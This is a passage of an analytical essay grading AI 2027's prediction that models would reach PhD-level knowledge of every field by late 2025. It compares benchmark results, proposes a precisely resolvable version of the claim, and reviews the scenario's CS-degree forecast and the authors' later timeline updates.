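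None of these assessments includes a verdict on the knowledge claim, and neither does the forecasting site Manifold, where users bet play money on five of the scenario's predictions. The creator of Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026* avoids questions that nobody could resolve accurately, and a question about PhD-level knowledge of every field would surely be one.

A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that people were grading the scenario's numbers rigorously while its claims about whether models are aligned remained essentially unfalsifiable. The scenario's claim about knowledge hasn't been graded either. That omission is harder to justify, because exams have been used to test knowledge for centuries, while researchers don't yet know how to measure alignment well.

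### A verdict under each reading

Agent-1 was an internal model, so a strict test would compare it with companies' internal models in December 2025. Those were probably somewhat better than the public ones. In September 2025, for example, an experimental OpenAI model solved all 12 problems in a prestigious university programming contest, while GPT-5 solved 11 on its first attempt. But a reader commenting on the February grading thought the delay before release had shrunk to about a month. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 all came out in the last two months of the year, so they are reasonable stand-ins for the internal models.

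| Reading | Evidence about models of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passing expert exams | 91.7% on GPQA Diamond, against about 81% for specialists | Right in the sciences, unproven in many other fields |
| Recalling facts reliably | About 53% correct on AA-Omniscience | Wrong, at least without search |
| Doing professional work | At least as good as a professional's in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons | Partly right, for well-defined tasks |
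| Doing original research | No better than chance at predicting which research ideas would work | Wrong, but the scenario didn't claim it |

We would be more confident in the verdict on exams if anyone had compared late-2025 models with specialists outside the sciences. The best score on Encyclo-K, the exam built from textbooks in 11 disciplines, was about 62%, but no people took it, so we can't tell whether someone with a doctorate in agriculture would have beaten GPT-5.1 on the agriculture questions. The models' low scores on Humanity's Last Exam don't refute the claim either, because many of the answers in its key were wrong.

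The scenario's other description holds up much better on recall than the PhD phrase. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of a large sample of facts from Wikipedia, far more facts than any human knows. But an expert also has to be dependable, and on AA-Omniscience GPT-5 usually guessed when it didn't know the answer. Agent-1 could browse the web, which would have prevented many such errors, but AI 2027 lists browsing in addition to the model's knowledge, so that knowledge has to be judged without it.

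GDPval's detailed instructions for professional tasks are close to the careful management that Agent-1 needed. The biggest change of late 2025 was in programming. *November Inflection* (2026) describes the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November as a key moment. Its author, a programmer for almost four decades, stopped writing code by hand around then. This is one person's experience of one profession, but it fits the scenario's focus on code.

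The AI Futures Project found that models were helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of AI research. The test with research ideas used o3, which was no longer the best model by December. Even so, nothing published about the models of 2025 suggests that they could do a doctoral student's work from start to finish.

AI 2027's claim fails if read literally, because it covers every field and AI 2027 had no evidence for most of them. AI 2027 was right if it meant that a model would answer graduate-level questions in the well-documented sciences about as well as a specialist.

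### How much was already true in April 2025

A forecast deserves more credit when it predicts a change. If the claim is read as being about exams, much of it described models that people could already use. In March 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% on GPQA Diamond, above the specialists' 81%. Models had broad factual knowledge even before that, since GPT-4 earns most of the points for general knowledge in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues.

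During 2025, models improved most at carrying out tasks. According to Epoch AI, the best score on OSWorld rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year. Scores on GPQA Diamond can't rise as much because models already score 84%. But Li's test of obscure facts also showed no clear increase in what models of a given size know, even though most of those facts left plenty of room to improve.

The part of the sentence about bioweapons was a bolder prediction. Epoch AI's article reports a survey of 421 forecasters, most of whom expected AI to transform the world within 15 years. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons to High by the end of 2025, and OpenAI did. *AI 2027* had a useful hint that many of these forecasters lacked, since OpenAI had written in February 2025 that its models were on the cusp of helping novices with such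 weapons. *AI 2027* still deserves some credit for the warning about misuse, but much less for the knowledge on which it based that warning.

### A version that could have been settled

The survey also shows how to write a better forecast. Each question included a measure, a threshold or number, a date, and the current value. But a forecast that depends on a company's own designation can still fail if the company changes its rules. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, and it never got an answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

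A checkable version of the knowledge claim might read:

> By December 31, 2025, a company will have released a language model that, without search or other tools, scores at least as high as the typical recent PhD in at least 36 of 40 academic disciplines.

The test would cover 40 disciplines picked at random from a fixed list, such as the 285 in SuperGPQA, so that nobody could choose the ones models are good at. Specialists in each discipline would write 100 new questions. A right answer would score one point, a wrong answer minus one, and a blank zero. Five people who had finished a doctorate in the discipline within the past five years would answer the same questions without looking anything up, and the model would have to match their median score.

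The wording is "36 of 40" because "every" is almost impossible to satisfy. A model that could match the graduates in 95% of all disciplines would have only about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of matching them in all 40 sampled disciplines, but about a 95% chance of matching them in at least 36. A model that could match them in only 80% of disciplines would reach 36 about 8% of the time. So the looser rule separates a model with very few gaps from one with many, which the strict rule can't do reliably.

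A reader of AI Futures Project's blog raised the same problem with the group's definition of AGI, which requires AI to match top experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". The reader compared this to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" the speed of light, where 99% is much harder than 98%. "Every field" allows no exceptions, but it doesn't specify whether a field is as broad as physics or as narrow as the study of neutron stars.

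Because a doctorate is so narrow, a model would beat graduates much more easily on questions from their whole discipline, which the version above uses, than on questions about their thesis subjects. Testing each graduate on their thesis subject would come closer to what a PhD certifies, and the models of 2025 would probably have lost in many more fields.

The penalty for wrong answers could also have changed the result. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 gave about 39 right answers and 49 wrong ones per 100 questions, for a score of −10. On questions that hard, a graduate who answered 15 correctly, got 5 wrong and left the rest blank would beat GPT-5 with a score of +10.

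The whole test would take 4,000 questions and 200 graduates. That is a large project, but Humanity's Last Exam had nearly 1,000 contributors. The test would settle the claim only for exams and recall. Professional work and research would need separate forecasts, with experts judging finished work.

### The computer science degree

In AI 2027, by late 2026 "the AIs can do everything taught by a CS degree" and the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. AI 2027 presents this as a new development, a year after Agent-1 acquired PhD-level knowledge of every field, including computer science. It evidently treats PhD-level knowledge of a subject as something a model can have before it can do everything an undergraduate learns to do.

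The later claim is much easier to check because it covers one subject, and universities already test people on it. Examiners could give a model the exams and coursework from several universities and mark its answers alongside students' answers without knowing which were the model's. Manifold's users put the claim's chance of coming true at 45% in October 2025 and 48% the following March. People who disagreed about AI's abilities may also have disagreed about what the question meant.

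Nobody seems to have run that test, but the claim is probably true by now for anything a student submits as text or code. Hundreds of textbooks cover the material, and a program can check many of the answers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported earlier in 2026 that models could often complete very large software projects whose results are easy to check. The word "everything" is still too broad, because many degrees also include group projects, presentations or work with hardware. Success in computer science, where AI companies have concentrated their training, is also weak evidence about other degrees.

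### The forecasts since then

The scenario's authors moved their expected dates later during 2025, then earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and estimated that AI was progressing 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

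The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

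This doesn't make the sentence about late 2025 any more accurate, because later events can't make a dated forecast correct. The evidence also concerns progress in AI research at one company. A model could speed up that research enormously while knowing little about beetles or Paraguayan law.

The update by Lifland and colleagues includes one forecast about expertise in general, a 35 to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is a far stronger claim than saying AI will have PhD-level knowledge of every field, and grading it will require first deciding what "virtually" means.
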